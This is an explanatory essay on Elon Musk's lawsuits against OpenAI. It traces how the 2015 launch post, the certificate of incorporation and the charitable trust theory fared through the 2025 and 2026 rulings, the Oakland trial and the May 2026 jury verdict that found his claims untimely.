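Musk's donations stopped as OpenAI's costs were rising quickly. At the end of 2017 the nonprofit had total assets of $10.5 million, less than three months of spending at its 2018 rate. Altman testified that it had "an extremely short runway of cash" and raised only half of its $100 million goal for 2018. Musk said that, as far as he knew, ending his donations had not left OpenAI unable to cover any critical expense. Both accounts can be true because, according to OpenAI's March 2024 post, quoted by TipRanks, Hoffman, another founding sponsor, covered salaries and operations while Musk withheld his money.

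## The launch post in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI twice in 2024 over what it had done with his donations. He filed the first case in California state court on 29 February, accusing the company of breaking a "founding agreement" to remain a nonprofit and share its technology. He withdrew it on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' motion to dismiss. On 5 August he sued again in federal court on 15 counts, including unjust enrichment and false advertising (Musk, 2024). By November the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) had 26 counts. The twentieth, breach of charitable trust, became the central claim.

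Musk relied on the launch post most directly in a racketeering count, which alleged that Altman and Brockman had used emails and OpenAI's website to trick him into donating. HackerNoon's *OpenAI's Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit* reproduces the August version of the complaint. Musk's lawyers left out the post's sentence about the $1 billion but quoted the founders' statements that the lab would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", that its aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders", and that any patents would "be shared with the world".

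The lawyers included these in a list of statements they said had been on OpenAI's website "from December 11, 2015 to today", but at least one statement in the list is newer. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" comes from OpenAI's charter, which Altman sent Musk in draft in April 2018, according to the complaint itself. Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts by then, so that line cannot have persuaded him to make them.

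The lines that do come from the launch post are also less firm than Musk's claims required. The founders described building value for everyone as an "aim", wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, and did not rule out a for-profit subsidiary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the racketeering counts and Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract well before trial.

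### The charitable trust argument

In a charitable trust, someone holds property and must use it for a stated charitable purpose. Under California law, creating one requires some property and a charitable purpose, and the person giving the property, called the settlor, must show an intention to create the trust.

Most donations do not meet this test. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law that American courts often follow, distinguishes a gift for a charity's general purposes from a gift for a specific one. A $1 million gift to a hospital creates a trust in this sense if the donor gives it to support medical research, but not if the hospital may use it as it likes. If the gift is for research, the hospital may not spend it on a car park.

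Musk's claim can be set out as four premises:

1. The founders stated a specific purpose, in the launch post and in related messages: a nonprofit that would share its technology for the public's benefit.
2. Musk gave his money for that purpose.
3. OpenAI accepted the money on those terms.
4. OpenAI's leaders later departed from them.

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI denied that the purpose was specific, arguing that the only restrictions Musk's lawyers had identified were its own public commitments, which apply to every gift it receives. OpenAI had also published an email that narrows what "open" meant. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science" once the lab got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." Musk had therefore accepted a limited version of openness five days before OpenAI received its first assets. The exchange does not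 help OpenAI on the other half of the purpose, which was staying a nonprofit.

Musk testified that he donated on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts with donor restrictions, and that Musk had access to them and never objected. Musk's clearest written condition is in a September 2017 email in which he threatened to stop funding the lab. He sent it after his last quarterly gift, so it could set terms for the rent he paid afterwards, but hardly for the $25 million he had already given.

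The third premise is the weakest, because Musk and OpenAI never signed a gift agreement. OpenAI also argued that the legal donors were YC Org and the charities that ran Musk's donor-advised funds, and that there was no evidence those donors had imposed conditions. Musk also listed his time, expertise and reputation as contributions, but OpenAI replied that a trust can only hold property, and that labour and know-how are not property.

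Musk's claim that OpenAI had changed course was stronger. After creating its for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. OpenAI argued that its mission needed more capital than donors would provide. Musk had recognised the same problem when he proposed attaching the lab to Tesla "as its cash cow", although he insisted during those talks that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Brockman's private notes are awkward for OpenAI because he wrote in November 2017 that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

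Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had similar doubts in March 2018. After reading Altman's plans for a commercial venture, he wondered whether the "big OpenAI donors" knew about them. He could not imagine that the donors had funded "an open effort" so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. Scott was guessing at their motives, but his guess is evidence of how an informed outsider understood OpenAI's purpose before anyone sued over it.

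### The post and the certificate of incorporation

When OpenAI published the launch post, it had already stated its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015. The corporation's "specific purpose" was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The founders promised that the public would benefit from the results, and that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

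That wording comes from the original certificate, which OpenAI amended in April 2020. In the amended version, the corporation seeks to "distribute" its technology instead of open-sourcing it. Anyone who quotes that version as the founding promise leaves out the open-source wording, which is the most useful part for Musk.

The certificate has a legal force that a blog post lacks, because it defines the corporation's purpose. Its wording is also more cautious. The founders told the public that patents would be shared, but in the certificate they promised only to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable". The two documents are closer on private profit, because the certificate states that the corporation is not organised "for the private gain of any person".

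Relying on the certificate creates a problem for Musk, because the phrase "specific purpose" sounds like what a charitable trust requires but describes the purpose of the whole corporation. OpenAI argued that a gift for everything a charity does is a general gift. The launch post's funding sentence supports that argument, because the founders wrote that the nine sponsors were donating "to support OpenAI" and named no project or condition.

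### Can a recruiting announcement set the terms of a gift?

Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the announcement was meant to attract talent. In the same email, which is in the published archive, he drafted an opening that described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Altman sent back a revised version that day. Musk had helped write the announcement that Altman emailed him "for his review" on 8 December, but his lawyers' August 2024 complaint listed it among the messages allegedly used to defraud him.

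This damages a fraud claim, because it is hard to argue that Musk was deceived by a sentence he wrote himself. But it could help a trust claim. A trust depends on the intention of the person giving the property, and Musk, the largest donor, wrote weeks before the first money arrived that the lab would be a nonprofit with no duty to make a profit.

The intended audience does not settle the matter either. A charity that advertises for doctors to staff a free clinic also describes the clinic, and a donor may well give because of that description. The donor would still need some link between the advertisement and the gift, such as a covering letter saying that the money is for the clinic as advertised. Musk had no such link to the launch post. The post also announced commitments already made, so its publication cannot have persuaded any of the nine sponsors to make them, though it may record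 what they had been told.

Sutskever's January 2016 email weakens the link further. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". If the founders saw openness partly as a way to hire people, a promise to publish looks more like a description of current policy than a permanent condition on the money. The nonprofit commitment is different because they also put it in the certificate and repeated it to Musk when he threatened to stop paying. The post is reasonable evidence of what the founders intended, but it contains too little detail to be the terms of a gift.

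### Applying the argument to Infosys

If the post alone had created a charitable trust, it would have created one for every donor it named. Infosys could then have complained in 2019 that OpenAI had used its gift of roughly $3 million to build a business for investors. Infosys was not a party to the case, so no court has considered its gift.

A court would first need to know what Infosys paid, when, and to whom. If Infosys gave cash directly to OpenAI, it would avoid the dispute over intermediaries that Musk faced. The court would then look for a gift letter or emails saying what the money was for. Without them, Infosys would have only the public statements and a weaker case than Musk, who had years of correspondence with the founders.

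Infosys's known intentions do not suggest a restricted gift. Altman had pitched Sikka a venture "untethered" from its funders, which is nearly the opposite of a conditional gift. Sikka later explained that Infosys needed an AI platform, which is a business interest and not a charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers had argued that the rule about general gifts applies to members of the public and not to a charity's founders. The judge called this argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it, but it would not have helped Infosys, which was a sponsor and not a founder.

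A California statute also requires charities to use contributions for the purposes they declared when soliciting them. OpenAI argued that the statute did not cover Musk because he was a member of the organisation when he was asked for money. That argument might not apply to Infosys. According to OpenAI, though, only the state's attorney general, or someone acting with the attorney general's authority, can sue under the statute.

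AWS would face another difficulty because, if labour cannot be trust property, OpenAI could argue that time on another company's computers cannot be either. AWS might then have no property for a trust to hold.

### The 2025 and 2026 rulings

Many lawyers doubted that Musk could get this far. In October 2024 Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, told Fortune (2024) that when donors try to take back gifts or control how charities use them, "all those cases fail."

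Gonzalez Rogers was less sure, and on 4 March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she considered emails between the founders from 2015 to 2017 and Musk's later posts on X, but found no separate contract or gift document. She called Musk's chance of proving his case "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction because a plaintiff must show that he is likely to win.

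The judge rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence the founders had sought Musk's donations on these terms. She also wrote that if a trust existed, preventing its breach would be in the public interest, and she offered an early trial. Meyer (2025) emphasised in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* that the ruling left a central question open. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School took the ruling to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

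She does not mention the launch post in her analysis. She used the certificate as the source for OpenAI's public purpose, and the message she cited from the time of the launch was a private one in which Musk congratulated the founders on "a great beginning".

On 15 January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. OpenAI had relied on a decision about Philip Pinkert, a donor who sued the charity running his donor-advised fund over its fees. An appeals court ruled that Pinkert could not sue because he had given up control of the money. According to the text on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's position different because he was suing the charity that finally received the money, and he had used his right to advise the funds where to send it. She held that Musk did not lose his standing, meaning his right to bring the claim, by giving through an intermediary.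 She wrote that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

She also found that a donor's purpose can match a charity's existing mission and still be specific enough for a trust. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research is specific enough. This finding helped Musk, but he still had to prove at trial that he had attached his two terms, because that fact was disputed.

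The post has only a minor role in this second ruling. The judge cited it as evidence that Musk and Altman were co-chairs, and mentioned that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had sent it to colleagues the day after the launch. She quoted none of its promises, and she did not treat it as the source of a trust in either ruling.

### The $1 billion at trial

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, with the launch post as Exhibit 17. Legum (2026) reported in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". Musk testified that he had given OpenAI "$38 million of essentially free funding" and that it had used the money to create an $800 billion company. He sought $134 billion in damages.

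OpenAI's lawyer used the launch post's sentence about funding, which Musk's side had left out of its racketeering count. On cross-examination, Musk conceded that he had spoken of committing up to $1 billion. Because he had given $38 million, he appeared to be holding OpenAI to its commitments without having met his own.

Musk's failure to pay his full pledge hurt his credibility more than his legal claim. If he had given the $38 million in trust, OpenAI would have had to use it properly whether or not he gave any more. OpenAI complained about the unpaid pledge in its counterclaims but did not sue him for the rest of the money. It sued for unfair competition and interference with its business.

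Musk wanted the post's sentences about purpose to bind OpenAI but treated the $1 billion as an upper limit, while OpenAI wanted to hold him to the $1 billion and denied that the sentences about purpose had created any duty to donors. OpenAI's other documents support Musk's claim about the purpose better than OpenAI's claim about the money, because the founders also put the nonprofit purpose in the certificate, whereas OpenAI apparently never recorded the $1 billion in its accounts as money owed to it.

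### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had filed his claims too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it. The jurors answered only questions about the deadlines and did not decide the allegations, according to The Decoder (2026).

Fraud and constructive fraud were no longer part of the case by then, although in January the judge had allowed both to go to trial. Without those claims, the launch post mattered less, because it had first entered the federal case as an alleged deception. It was still useful to Musk only as evidence of a purpose.

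In January the dispute over timing had concerned the fraud claim, which has a three-year limit in California, and the unjust enrichment claim, for which the limit was two years. Musk sued in August 2024, so the fraud claim was late if he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts before August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the date was August 2022. OpenAI had not raised a time limit against the charitable trust claim in its October motion, but had disputed Musk's standing and the existence of a trust.

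Musk said he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. There was considerable evidence that he knew earlier. Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk replied by asking Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft seemed "like the opposite of open". The delay was harder to explain given his favourite line from the launch post, because anyone who had relied on value "for everyone rather than shareholders" had reason to object once OpenAI announced that it was taking on investors.

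The verdict did not settle whether the founders' statements and Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached it. It also did not cover the antitrust claims or OpenAI's counterclaims, which the judge had set aside for a second phase. Another donor could still cite her January ruling on intermediaries, but a trial court's decision does not bind other judges.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that letting the result stand would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. As of early December 2026, there were no reliable reports that Musk had filed an appeal or that the court had ruled on one.
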